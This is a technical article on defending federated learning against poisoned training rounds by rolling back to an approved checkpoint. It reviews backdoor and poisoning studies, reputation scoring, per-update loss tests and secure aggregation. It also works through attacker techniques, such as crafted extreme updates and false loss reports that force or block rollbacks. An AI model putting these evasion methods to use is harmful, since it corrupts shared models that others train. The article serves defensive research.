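# Rolling Back to the Last Approved Checkpoint as a Safeguard Against Poisoned Training Rounds

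## What a poisoned round does to a model

Rolling back to the last approved checkpoint is a safeguard for machine-learning models that developers train in rounds, using data or updates from parties that may not all be trustworthy. A round is one training cycle that produces a new version of the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, along with anything else needed to resume training. Poisoning means tampering with the data or updates, either to make the model worse in general or to plant behaviour its owners did not intend. The fullest published work on the safeguard concerns federated learning, in which a server combines updates that many clients compute on data they keep to themselves.

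### One round of federated learning

The standard example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. The best training data is what people actually type, but that includes passwords and private messages, which are good reasons not to collect it. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) named federated learning and described a method, federated averaging, that leaves the text on the phones. At the start of each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients (here, phones) and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client adjusts the parameters to fit its own data better, making one or more passes over that data, and returns the result. The server then averages the results parameter by parameter, weighting each client in proportion to its number of examples.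 The next round starts from this averaged model.

A model fits a set of examples better when its loss on them is lower. Loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are, averaged over the examples. If the model predicts 3 where the right answer is 5, one common formula squares the difference to give a loss of 4. Training lowers the loss on whatever data the clients hold. Validation loss is the same average over data that was not used to compute the update being judged. Only validation loss gives some idea of how the new model will do on examples it has not just been trained on.

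Averaging two models' parameters works only if the models started training from the same point. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that they had trained from different random starting points, and the result was bad. When the two models shared a starting point, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either of them. Every client in a round therefore has to start from the same model, which is the one the previous round produced.

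Even if the data stays on the phone, an update can reveal some of it. In many keyboard models, some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can list those words. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) proposed secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the combined update. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and agree on 40. The server receives 43 and −35, from which it can work out the sum, 8, but not either client's value. The full protocol does this for every pair of clients and every parameter, and it still works if some phones drop out partway through.

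*DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a more efficient protocol of this type, treats such protection as a central requirement for practical systems. However, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main platforms in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* and found that more than half of the industrial ones do not use secure aggregation. On platforms that do use it, the server cannot inspect individual updates for signs of tampering.

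### Poisoning, and what merely resembles it

Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse at everything. A client might send random noise instead of an honest update, or compute an honest update and reverse its direction. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls these availability attacks because they make the model unusable. It notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal them, because the damage is large and affects all inputs.

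A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. In the first published case, which NIST dates to 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier they trained then assigned any image with the patch to the class the attacker had chosen. NIST has a separate category for attacks that change the model's answer on a few particular examples without a patch or other trigger. They count as backdoors here too, because the model still works normally for everyone else and its average loss may hardly move.

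Loss also rises when nobody is attacking. Developers of large language models are familiar with loss spikes, which are sharp jumps in an otherwise steady training loss. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on one such model, attributes spikes largely to learning rates that are too aggressive (the learning rate sets the size of each training step) and to running estimates inside the training algorithm that lag behind events. Most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applied the same count to a newer model of similar design and found only 52% of its spikes in the first 40%, so a late spike is not necessarily suspicious. The size of the training gradient, an obvious candidate for an early warning, gave little notice of the spikes.

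These are training-loss measurements from models that a single organisation trained on its own data. Federated training adds another source of noise because the clients' data differ and the mix can change from round to round. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy swung by 2 to 3% per round in a simulated surveillance-video system with four clients, all of them honest. A worse score after a round therefore has several possible causes, and a model can contain a backdoor even when its score is good.

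### One update against five

Federated averaging is vulnerable because a single extreme update can shift the average. For example, in a round with six clients, five honest clients might propose changing a parameter by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, which add up to 0.50. If the sixth is also honest and proposes 0.10, the average is 0.10. If it sends −6.50 instead, the total is −6.00 and the average is −1.00, so the parameter moves ten times as far as the honest clients proposed, in the opposite direction.

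The attacker in the example could have chosen any value in place of −1.00. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one bad participant can set an average, or any other weighted sum in which it has a share, to any value it likes. With six equal shares, the attacker sends six times the desired result minus the sum of the other five updates. The proof assumes that the attacker knows those updates exactly, but damaging the model doesn't require that precision. If the attacker guesses that the honest total is 0.60 when it is really 0.50, the average comes out at −1.02 instead of −1.00.

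Weighting clients by how much data they have can make matters worse, since a client may lie about the amount. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on federated learning, gives every client an equal share for this reason, though equal shares do not address the −6.50.

The same thing happens in an actual training run. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, Assumpcao and Villas (2025) trained a small network with twelve clients, six of them in each round. Plain averaging settled at about 80% accuracy when all twelve were honest, but broke down completely when one sent random noise.

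An obvious fix is to take the median of the six proposals, which in the example is 0.095, close to the honest value. A similar method is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest proposals before averaging. Both require the server to see the individual values, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent, and both work only if the attackers are a small enough minority of the round's participants.

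### Why the damage can last

Each round starts from the model that the previous one produced, so the damage from a poisoned round carries into later rounds, where honest clients train the damaged model. Expelling the attacker does not change this. As *FedTrident* (2026) points out, a client's past updates stay in the model after the client has gone, and they have also shaped what every other client has computed since.

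Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, ran an early test of whether later honest rounds repair the damage. They simulated 100 devices, five of them malicious, and used two standard sets of small images. Ten devices took part in each round. In about one round in ten, all five malicious devices joined five honest ones and tried to make the model give a wrong label to one chosen image. The server combined the updates using the median or the trimmed mean, but neither defence could be expected to hold with half the updates poisoned. The researchers counted how many attack-free rounds passed before the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50%. Ten rounds were not enough, even when the server trimmed away 80% of the updates. With ten chosen images instead of one, the effect wore off sooner, mostly in five to nine rounds.

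Their explanation is worth following, because it also suggests when damage should heal. Call the gap between the poisoned model's parameters and the parameters it would have had without the attack δ. In the simplest case, with one parameter, an honest training step changes the gap approximately like this:

new δ = (1 − η × h) × old δ

Here η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the honest clients' loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameter moves. With η at 0.01 and h at 10, each step removes a tenth of the gap, and about an eighth of it is left after twenty steps. With h at 0, the slope is the same at the poisoned value as at the clean one, so honest training moves both by the same amount and the gap never shrinks. A real model has so many parameters that the curvature is close to zero in many directions, and damage in those directions survives.

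Sun and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly the honest clients' curvature acted on the gap after each of ten attacks. The value was 3.56 after the first attack, in round 5, and that attack's effect faded quickly. The value was between 0 and 0.07 after the other nine attacks, and their effects lasted until the next attack.

The experiment is good evidence that a polluted model can stay polluted, but it has two limitations. The attack was a backdoor in the broad sense, aimed at a chosen image, so it is not direct evidence about untargeted damage. It was also unrealistically well coordinated, so the experiment is poor evidence about how often models become polluted. If the server drew its ten devices from the hundred at random, it would select all five malicious ones together about once in 300,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues also criticize much of the poisoning literature as unrealistic,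 and found that several attacks lost their effectiveness, or visibly harmed the model's normal performance, under practical constraints.

Backdoors also persisted in later work with random selection, though for widely varying lengths of time. Dao and colleagues gave an attacker 10% of the clients for 300 rounds, then ran 300 clean rounds under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a fixed trigger pattern still worked more than half the time for 263 of the clean rounds. On a set of handwritten characters, it did so for 48 rounds. Some other attacks lasted zero rounds by this measure on the photographs, mostly because they had taken hold only weakly. One never reached 50% even while the attack was running. Kaur and colleagues also found traces of a backdoor hundreds of rounds after the attack ended.

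However, models can also recover once poisoning stops. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), malicious clients mislabelled one class of training images for the first 75 rounds. The model got worse at recognising that class during the attack but recovered quickly afterwards, and it eventually performed as well as an unpoisoned model, though it took longer to get there. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) found a similar recovery after 120 poisoned rounds. In both studies, poisoning late in training did more harm because few clean rounds remained to undo it. These results fit the curvature account reasonably well, since honest clients train on correctly labelled images of the attacked class, which directly counteracts the damage.

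By that reasoning, honest training should also repair small amounts of untargeted damage, since such damage raises everyone's loss. But the formula is an approximation for small gaps, and an update like the −6.50 above leaves a large one. Assumpcao and Villas report that after a severe attack, training may fail to regain its accuracy even over several clean rounds. This is the most direct evidence on severe damage, the case that matters most here, but it is thin because it comes from a small network, synthetic data and a dozen clients. Honest training can also fail to recover a model when there was no attack. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes training runs in which the loss jumped and did not come back down however long training continued.

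Restoring a model from before the jump in loss avoids waiting to see whether later rounds repair the damage. In Assumpcao and Villas's method, the server saves a checkpoint each time the model passes a check on its validation loss. If a later round raises that loss beyond a set tolerance, the server discards the result and restores the latest approved checkpoint, so the next honest round starts from a model that passed. The check needs only the combined model, so it can work alongside secure aggregation.

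## How the rollback rule works, step by step

Assumpcao and Villas presented their method Fast, Private, and Protected (FPP) at an IEEE conference in 2024. Besides rolling back the model, FPP chooses which clients train in each round and keeps a reputation score for every client. It bases all three on the losses that clients report when they test the current model on their own data.

### Where the losses come from

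Under plain federated averaging, clients do not report how well the current model works. Under FPP they do, because it selects clients by Power-of-Choice, which Cho, Wang and Joshi proposed in *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020). The server first draws a group of candidates and sends them the model. Each candidate reports the model's loss on its own data, and the candidates with the highest losses train in that round. The rationale is that the model can learn the most from data it handles badly. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, training converged up to three times as fast as with random selection.

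Cho and colleagues also proved, for a restricted class of loss functions, that favouring some clients to gain speed can leave a permanent error, because the model settles on a solution that suits those clients better than the whole population. This error was negligible in their experiments.

When the server draws candidates, FPP gives a better chance to clients with higher reputations, whereas Power-of-Choice favours clients with more data. The server also averages the reported losses to estimate the current model's validation loss. Several earlier defences test each new model on a public dataset, which may not exist or may look little like the clients' data. FPP tests on the clients' real data, and the test adds almost no work because the selection step already needs the losses.

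Preferring clients with high losses fits poorly with a defence against poisoning, though. A client with mislabelled data will honestly report a high loss on a good model, so the server tends to pick it for training. A dishonest client can make up a high loss to get picked. Cho and colleagues themselves cite work on centralised training that prefers low-loss examples to limit the influence of outliers.

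### One round, in order

Assumpcao and Villas set the method out in three algorithms. Algorithm 1 is the main loop. The server starts with random parameters, gives every client a reputation of 1 and has no approved checkpoint yet. In each round it calls Algorithm 2 to choose the clients that will train, and Algorithm 2 in turn calls Algorithm 3 to judge the model that the previous round produced. Written out as one sequence, a round goes like this:

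1. The server draws k′ candidates, weighted by reputation, and sends them the current model.
2. Each candidate computes the model's loss on its own data and reports it.
3. The server averages the reported losses. Call the result e.
4. The server compares e with e\* × γ, where e\* is the loss of the last approved checkpoint and γ is the tolerance. If e is higher, the server discards the model, restores the checkpoint and lowers the reputation of every client that trained in the previous round. Otherwise it saves the model as the new approved checkpoint, updates e\* and raises those clients' reputations.
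5. After a rollback, the server draws a new set of k′ candidates, who report their losses on the restored model. The server needs these losses to choose who trains, but it does not repeat the check, since the restored model has already passed.
6. The k candidates with the highest losses each train for one pass over their data, and the server averages the results into a new model.

Secure aggregation can hide the individual updates in the last step, but not the candidates' losses in step 2, because the server must see each one to rank them.

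With this order of steps, the server evaluates a round only at the start of the next one. It therefore sends a poisoned model to k′ clients before it detects a problem. This does little harm if the clients only measure the model's loss, but it would matter on phones that use each new model as soon as it arrives.

The delay also leaves the final model unchecked. Algorithm 1 runs for a fixed number of rounds and ends by averaging the updates from the last one, with no later round to check the result. An attacker who trains in the last round therefore gets past FPP without having to fool the check. An easy fix is to run steps 1 to 4 once more after the last round or to deliver the last approved checkpoint instead of the final model.

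### Five rounds with one attack

The following example uses invented losses and a tolerance of 1.25, the value that Assumpcao and Villas used. M0 is the initial model, M1 is the model that round 1 produces, and so on. One of the clients that train in round 3 is an attacker.

| Round | Model tested | Its loss | Limit (e\* × 1.25) | Decision | Checkpoint and e\* afterwards | Model the round produces |
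|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M0 | 1.80 | none yet | approve | M0, 1.80 | M1 |
| 2 | M1 | 1.20 | 2.25 | approve | M1, 1.20 | M2 |
| 3 | M2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | approve | M2, 1.00 | M3 (poisoned) |
| 4 | M3 | 3.00 | 1.25 | discard M3, restore M2 | M2, 1.00 | M4, trained from M2 |
| 5 | M4 | 1.10 | 1.25 | approve | M4, 1.10 | M5 |

Round 3 looks normal at first because its check covers M2, which is fine, and the attack comes in the training step that follows. The server detects the problem in round 4, when the candidates report an average loss of 3.00, above the limit of 1.25. It restores M2, and the clients that train in round 4 start from that model. Under plain averaging, they would have started from M3.

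The attack has wasted one round of training and added one set of evaluations. The model keeps everything it learned in rounds 1 and 2. The honest clients' contributions from round 3 are lost because the server has only the combined update and cannot separate their part from the attacker's.

In round 5, M4 turns out slightly worse than the checkpoint it started from, although everyone who trained it was honest. Its loss is 10% above the reference, within the 25% allowance, so the server approves it. The reference then becomes 1.10, which raises the limit for round 6 to 1.375.

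### A slip in the printed algorithm

Algorithm 3, as printed in the FPP paper, does not do what the table shows. When it approves a model, it saves that model with the loss from the previous round's check, so the saved loss is one round older than the saved model.

While training goes well, this only makes the check more lenient. In the example, the server would save M2 with M1's loss of 1.20 in round 3. The limit in round 4 would then be 1.50 instead of 1.25, but the server would still catch M3.

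After a rollback, the rule can approve a poisoned model. In round 5, the server approves M4 but sets the reference to the loss from the previous round's check, which is the poisoned M3's loss of 3.00. The limit for round 6 is therefore 3.75. If the attacker trains again in round 5 and does the same damage, M5 has a loss of about 3.00 and passes. The server saves M5 as its approved checkpoint and pairs it with M4's loss of 1.10. From then on, it rejects every model with a loss above 1.375 and restores M5 each time. Training stays stuck on a poisoned model unless a single honest round can bring the loss from 3.00 down to 1.375.

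The code behind the experiments probably pairs each model with its own loss, because the attacker was active often enough to trigger this failure early on and FPP still converged. The fix is to save each model together with the loss the server has just measured for it.

The algorithms and text also contain smaller errors. Algorithm 3 makes its exception for the first check at round 0, but the round counter starts at 1, so the server's first check uses a reference that does not exist. Algorithm 1 trains from model t − 1 and stores the result as model t + 1. The text describes a comparison with the previous round's loss instead of the last approved checkpoint's loss.

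### Six suspects for each bad round

Rollback alone would let the same attacker spoil round after round. The model would be safe, but training would hardly advance. The reputation scores are meant to keep the attacker out of later rounds. Under secure aggregation the server cannot tell which client sent the bad update, so it penalises every client that trained in the discarded round and relies on later rounds to clear the honest ones.

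Each client starts with a reputation of 1. A discarded round multiplies the reputation of its participants by 0.85, and an approved round multiplies it by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. One approved round cancels one penalty, since 0.85 × 1.2 is 1.02. An honest client that trains alongside the attacker therefore drops to 0.85 and returns to 1 after its next approved round, while an attacker that poisons every round it joins has no approved rounds to restore its reputation.

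In the experiments with twelve clients, the attacker's score ended at about 0.05, while every honest client's was 0.85 or above. Falling from 1 to 0.05 takes about 18 penalties with no recovery in between (0.85^18 ≈ 0.054). With six clients training per round, those 18 discarded rounds would also have given the eleven honest clients 90 penalties, or about eight each. Judging by the honest clients' final scores, later rounds cancelled nearly all of these, so penalizing the whole group worked in this case.

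A reputation of 0.05 reduces how often the attacker trains. In each round, the server draws nine of the twelve clients as candidates, and six of those nine train. With equal reputations, each client is a candidate in 75% of rounds and trains in about half. If the server draws the candidates one at a time in proportion to reputation, an attacker at 0.05 among eleven clients at 1 is a candidate in about 7% of rounds and trains in about 5%. Assumpcao and Villas also found that accuracy fluctuated less as training went on, which they attribute to the attacker being selected less often.

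However, the scheme depends on the attacker never behaving well. With multipliers of 0.85 and 1.2, a client's reputation declines in the long run only if the server discards more than about 53% of the rounds in which it trains. An attacker that poisons every second round it joins would alternate between reputations of 0.85 and 1 and keep training in roughly half of all rounds. The rollback would still undo each attack, but training would lose about a quarter of its rounds indefinitely. Honest clients also start close to the 53% threshold. When six of the twelve clients are chosen at random, an honest client in the group is there with the attacker 45% of the time.

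The cap of 1 on reputation also matters, but Algorithm 3 as printed omits it. Without the cap, a client that behaved well for ten rounds would reach a reputation of 6.2 and need twelve penalties to fall back below 1.

*Rápido, Privado e Protegido* (Assumpção and Villas, 2024), a paper in Portuguese by the same two researchers, describes a variant with two thresholds and harsher penalties for repeat offenders. A rise in loss above 15% lowers the participants' reputations but leaves the model in place, and a rise above 25% lowers them more and triggers the rollback. The penalty also grows with each consecutive bad round. For rises above 25%, a participant's reputation is multiplied by 1, then 0.85, then 0.85² and so on, so the first offence carries no penalty and seven in a row push a reputation below 0.05. One good round resets the count. The variant removes a persistent attacker much faster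 than FPP does, but an attacker that poisons every second round it joins would never lose any reputation.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, each of the twelve clients ran in its own isolated software container and communicated with the server as a separate device would. The researchers generated the data with a tool that Caldas, Duddu and colleagues introduced in *LEAF* (2018), a set of benchmarks for federated learning. Each example is a list of ten numbers that the model has to assign to one of six classes. LEAF gives every simulated client its own rule connecting inputs to classes, typical inputs, and number of examples, from about five to 1,000. The clients therefore disagree even when all are honest.

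The model was a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and about 136,000 parameters in total. The server chose six clients for each round from nine candidates. In one run all clients were honest, in another one client sent noise, and in a third that client trained properly but reversed the direction of its update. Assumpcao and Villas compared FPP with plain federated averaging, Power-of-Choice, the median and the trimmed mean. They used the median and the trimmed mean in the parameter-by-parameter form that Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018).

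The Portuguese paper tested its variant in a larger simulation with 345 clients, seven of which trained in each round. Three of the clients, less than 1%, were attackers. The researchers ran each scenario three times, for 300 rounds each time. The table gives approximate final accuracies from both papers.

| Method | 12 clients, all honest | 12 clients, one sending noise | 345 clients, all honest | 345 clients, three sending strong noise | 345 clients, three reversing updates |
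|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPP (12 clients) or its variant (345) | 80% | near 80% | 80% | above 80% | near 80% |
| Power-of-Choice | 80% | breaks down | 80% | breaks down | fails to converge |
| Federated averaging | 80% | breaks down | 70% | breaks down | fails to converge |
| Trimmed mean | 60% | near 80% | 70% | breaks down | just above 50% |
| Median | 60% | 60% | 56% | unaffected by the attack | unaffected by the attack |

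With twelve clients, reversed updates gave much the same picture as noise, and FPP again recovered.

The comparison with plain averaging and Power-of-Choice is convincing. Neither has any defence, and both failed under attack, as expected. FPP also averages, but it was almost as accurate under the same attacks as without them. The rollback evidently works when the damage is large and sudden.

The median's low accuracy also makes sense. The guarantees that Yin and colleagues proved assume that all clients draw their data from the same source, and LEAF is designed to break that assumption. Suppose a parameter matters only for a type of example that one client in six has. That client proposes a change of 0.6 and the other five propose 0. The average is 0.1, but the median is 0, so the model never learns from those examples. Assumpção and Villas likewise suspect that the median discards relevant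 information along with the outliers.

The trimmed-mean results are harder to believe. With twelve clients, the trimmed mean scored near 80% with an attacker present and 60% without one. An attacker sending noise should not help, and Assumpcao and Villas offer no explanation. They do not report how many times they ran each experiment with twelve clients, so the gap could be due to chance.

With 345 clients, the trimmed mean broke down under strong noise, which is hard to explain. The server dropped the two highest and two lowest of seven values before averaging. If it did this for each parameter, as Yin and colleagues define the method, one or two attackers in a round could not push the result outside the range of the honest values. Three could, but a random draw of seven clients would include all three attackers only about once in 190,000 rounds, and each run lasted 300. Perhaps the implementation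 trimmed in some other way. Whether or not it did, these experiments are weak evidence that rollback beats a well-implemented trimmed mean. The better argument is that rollback, unlike the trimmed mean, works with secure aggregation.

The larger simulation also varied the noise strength. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 had no significant effect on any method's final accuracy, and no client lost reputation. At a standard deviation of 1, plain averaging, Power-of-Choice and the trimmed mean recovered by themselves after a small delay, while the variant of FPP made steadier progress. Those three methods collapsed permanently only above 100, so in this setting the rollback was helpful against moderate attacks but necessary only against extreme ones.

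Reputation worked less well in the larger simulation when the attackers reversed their updates. After 300 rounds, the lowest reputation was 0.38 among attackers and 0.61 among honest clients. Under that paper's penalty rule, four bad rounds in a row leave a client with exactly 0.38 and three leave it with 0.61, so the two lowest scores differed by the equivalent of one bad round. If selection were random, each client would train in only about six of the 300 rounds, which would give the server few chances to tell attackers from honest clients. According to the paper, a client's reputation also falls more slowly as it gets lower, because the client has fewer chances to submit bad updates.

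### Limits of the evidence

The twelve-client experiments had one attacker, which poisoned every round it joined and made no attempt to stay below the tolerance. Assumpcao and Villas also ran FPP itself with 345 clients, choosing seven from 32 candidates to train in each round. FPP and Power-of-Choice both converged faster than plain averaging. But all 345 clients were honest, so that run tested the selection of high-loss clients and not the rollback. The Portuguese paper partly fills this gap by including three attackers, but it tests a variant with different penalties.

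The choice of tolerance is the weakest point for anyone who wants to reuse the rule. Assumpcao and Villas found 1.25 by grid search, trying combinations of settings and keeping the best. They do not report results for the other values, so it is unclear whether 1.1 or 2 would have done nearly as well. A value tuned on synthetic data against two very destructive attacks may also be wrong for another model or a subtler attacker.

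They give no count of false rollbacks either, meaning rollbacks that discard a round nobody poisoned. Final accuracy reveals little about how often these happen, since a run can lose many honest rounds and still reach 80%. The Portuguese paper reports no false alarms when all 345 clients were honest. It also reports that every reputation stayed at 1, but that adds little, because its rule doesn't penalise a first offence and an isolated false alarm would not have changed any reputation.

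Neither paper includes a backdoor test. Both list backdoors as future work, along with attacks that extract private data despite secure aggregation. The FPP paper also lists image and language models.

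## Measuring the loss and choosing who reports it

FPP tests the combined model on data that the clients hold. A developer could instead test each client's update separately, or keep test examples on the server. These choices determine which attacks the check can detect, whether it can identify the attacker, and who could fool it.

### The combined model or each update

Testing each update separately can save the honest clients' work, which a rollback discards along with the attacker's. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proposed two early tests of this kind. For each client, the server builds two combined models, A with the client's contribution and B without it, and tries both on a small validation set. Error-rate-based rejection compares the shares of examples that the two models get wrong (E), and loss-function-based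 rejection compares their losses (L):

error impact = E_A − E_B

loss impact = L_A − L_B

A large positive impact means the client makes the combined model worse. The server removes the c clients with the largest impact, where c is the highest number of attackers it expects, and combines the rest. In the earlier example with six clients, leaving out the attacker's −6.50 moves the average from −1.00 to 0.10, whereas leaving out an honest client's 0.10 moves it to −1.22. Only leaving out the attacker helps, so the attacker has the largest impact.

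Fang and colleagues tried both tests on a simple classifier of handwritten digits trained by 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The validation set had 100 examples. The attackers tailored their updates to either the trimmed mean or Krum, a rule that keeps only the client model closest to its neighbours. The table gives the share of test digits the final model got wrong.

| How the server combines models | Attack tailored to | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-based rejection | Loss-based rejection |
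|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

Loss was the better measure overall. One model in a hundred will seldom change the answer to any of 100 examples, but it can still shift the loss a little. Neither test helped Krum much, probably because leaving out one client at a time doesn't work against attackers who resemble each other. If Krum picks one attacker's model and the server leaves it out, Krum can pick another attacker's instead, and the loss hardly changes. Rejection sometimes made the result worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest models. The server removes c models in every round, but this did no measurable harm when nobody attacked.

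A slightly older test comes from Fung, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing in the Dark*, who adapted a method for screening training examples called reject on negative influence (RONI). From time to time, the server sends every client the same frozen copy of the model, M, and collects their updates. It scores client c's update Δ_c by the change in error on a validation set:

r_c = err(M) − err(M + Δ_c)

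A harmful update gets a negative score. The server adds up each client's scores, and a client whose total falls below a negative threshold must solve a harder computational puzzle before its next update. (The printed algorithm penalises totals above the threshold, which would punish the most helpful clients, but the text makes the intention clear.) The frozen copy looks like an ordinary training request, so an attacker cannot tell when it is being tested and behave well only then.

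The researchers tried this with eight clients and a model that predicts credit card defaults. When half the clients were malicious, the model began to deteriorate, but the server penalised all the attackers within 30 seconds and training recovered. When three quarters were malicious, the server penalised them too late. With lower thresholds, the server caught attackers faster but also penalised honest clients. In another test, every client was honest but added random noise to its updates to protect its privacy. With strong noise and a threshold of 0.5%, the server flagged every client and the model never converged. Such noise should affect a test of the combined model less, because independent noise partly cancels when the server averages the updates.

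Per-update tests have since reached language models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that lets anyone join a training run over the internet and pays them for useful updates. A validator scores an update Δ on a sample of data D:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model and β is a step size smaller than the learning rate, because one participant's update is noisier than the average of many. Even so, the same participant doing the same work could get very different scores in adjacent rounds. Rankings within a round were more informative, so Gauntlet converts the scores to rankings and keeps a long-run rating for each participant. The validator could test only five participants per round, so an attacker might get one bad update in before its rating fell. Gauntlet limits the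 damage by scaling all updates to the same size.

Gauntlet was first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then used the same score to train a model with 72 billion parameters, which matched or beat the older LLaMA-2-70B on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that testing each update is practical at scale, but weaker evidence about security, because we don't know how strong the attackers in a live run are, if there are any.

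All these tests need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *FedGT* (2023) instead lets the server see combined updates for small, overlapping groups. For example, nine clients could form a three-by-three grid, with each row and each column as a group. If only the second row and the third column fail the test, the client in both groups is the suspect. The server learns more than it would from one total for all nine, but it still doesn't see any single client's update. If the server can see individual updates, it can first remove suspicious ones and then check the combined model before saving a checkpoint.

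### The server's data or the clients'

A validation set on the server stays the same from round to round, so a rise in loss means that the model has changed. Clients also cannot misreport the result, because the server measures it. The main risk is that the set does not resemble the data the model will be used on. Suppose the clients' examples are split evenly between two types, but the second type makes up only 10% of the server's set. The loss is 0.60 on both types, and a poisoned round doubles it on the second. The average loss over the clients' data rises to 0.90, a 50% increase, but the server measures 0.66, a 10% increase.

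Recent proposals differ in how much they rely on the server's dataset. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) calculates each update's loss on trusted server data, sorts the updates into low-loss and high-loss groups, and keeps only the low-loss group. Its guarantees improve with the size and quality of that data. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) allows for a small dataset that may differ from the clients' data, but combines the loss test with outlier-resistant averaging. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) pays clients only for updates that pass a test on a private dataset.

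Whoever supplies the set can also influence the outcome. Fung and colleagues warn that a dishonest supplier could submit junk data and make honest clients look malicious.

Measuring the loss on clients' data solves the coverage problem, at least if the reporting clients are a fair sample. The reporting clients change between rounds, which adds noise that the tolerance has to allow for. In *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), clients that did not train in a round review each update by testing it on their own data. If clients hold very different mixes of classes, each reviewer tests on equal numbers of examples from every class, so that a client with mostly one class does not favour updates that only help with that class. However, reviewers must receive other clients' individual updates, which is worse for privacy than showing them only to the server.

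### What training loss misses

The training loss that clients already calculate is an unreliable check for poisoning because a model can fit poisoned data very well. If an attacker labels every cat as a dog and trains on those labels, the training loss falls as the model learns the wrong answer. Even without an attack, training loss is too optimistic as a measure of the whole model, because an update usually helps most on the data used to produce it. Gauntlet uses this effect to detect participants who skip the work. It assigns each participant its own data and checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that data than on a random sample.

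FPP does not fully avoid this bias. In the experiments with twelve clients, six trained in each round and nine tested the result, so at least three of the nine had trained in the round they were judging. With equal reputations, this overlap would average 4.5 clients. Zheng and colleagues exclude clients that trained in a round from reviewing it. With hundreds of clients, the overlap becomes small without such a rule.

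Fang and colleagues considered triggering a rollback when training error rose unusually, but dismissed the idea. When they attacked every round, training error kept falling until the model converged, so it would not have triggered a rollback. Validation loss might not have triggered one either. In one experiment, a digit classifier trained under attack had an error rate of 75% on new images, instead of 11% without the attack. Guessing among ten digits gives an error rate of 90%, so the model had still improved since the start, though far less than it should have. If attackers hold a model back from the first round, it may never get worse by any measure, and a rule that rejects a round only when the model gets worse can then approve every round.

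### One liar among nine reporters

Suppose nine clients report losses, the reference loss e\* is 0.60, and the tolerance γ is 1.25. The limit is 1.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, so the nine reports can add up to at most 9 × 0.75 = 6.75.

If the model is fine and eight honest clients each report a loss of 0.60, their total is 4.80. The ninth client can force a false rollback by reporting anything above 1.95. If the model has deteriorated and the eight each report 0.80, their total is 6.40. The ninth can get the model approved by reporting 0.35 or less, which hides a 33% rise in loss.

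The liar has more power to force a rollback than to prevent one. Under the usual formulas, loss cannot fall below zero, so a report of 0 prevents a rollback only if the honest clients' loss is no higher than 0.84. Reports have no maximum unless the server sets one. For a classifier with six classes, as in the FPP experiments, a model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. If the server capped reports at 1.79, a single liar could raise the average only to 0.73, just below the limit, though two liars could still force a rollback. A badly damaged model would still fail the check because the honest reports would be high too.

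FPP has a serious gap in its defense against false reports, because it lowers the reputations of the clients that trained but not of those that reported. A client could report an enormous loss during the check, then a tiny one after the rollback so that the server does not select it for training. With nine of twelve clients reporting, it could cancel the round in about three quarters of the checks. The honest clients' reputations would fall while its own stayed at 1, so the server would choose it as a reporter even more often. The attackers in Assumpcao and Villas's experiments tampered only with their updates, not with their loss reports.

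The simplest defence is to replace the average of the reports with the median, or with a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest reports. This works with secure aggregation, which does not hide the reported losses. The table shows the decisions with a limit of 0.75.

| Nine reports | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight honest at 0.60, one lie at 2.00 | 0.76, discard | 0.60, approve | 0.60, approve |
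| Eight honest at 0.80, one lie at 0.30 | 0.74, approve | 0.80, discard | 0.80, discard |
| Seven honest at 0.60, two lies at 2.00 | 0.91, discard | 0.60, approve | 0.80, discard |
| Six honest at 0.60, three honest at 1.50 | 0.90, discard | 0.60, approve | 0.86, discard |

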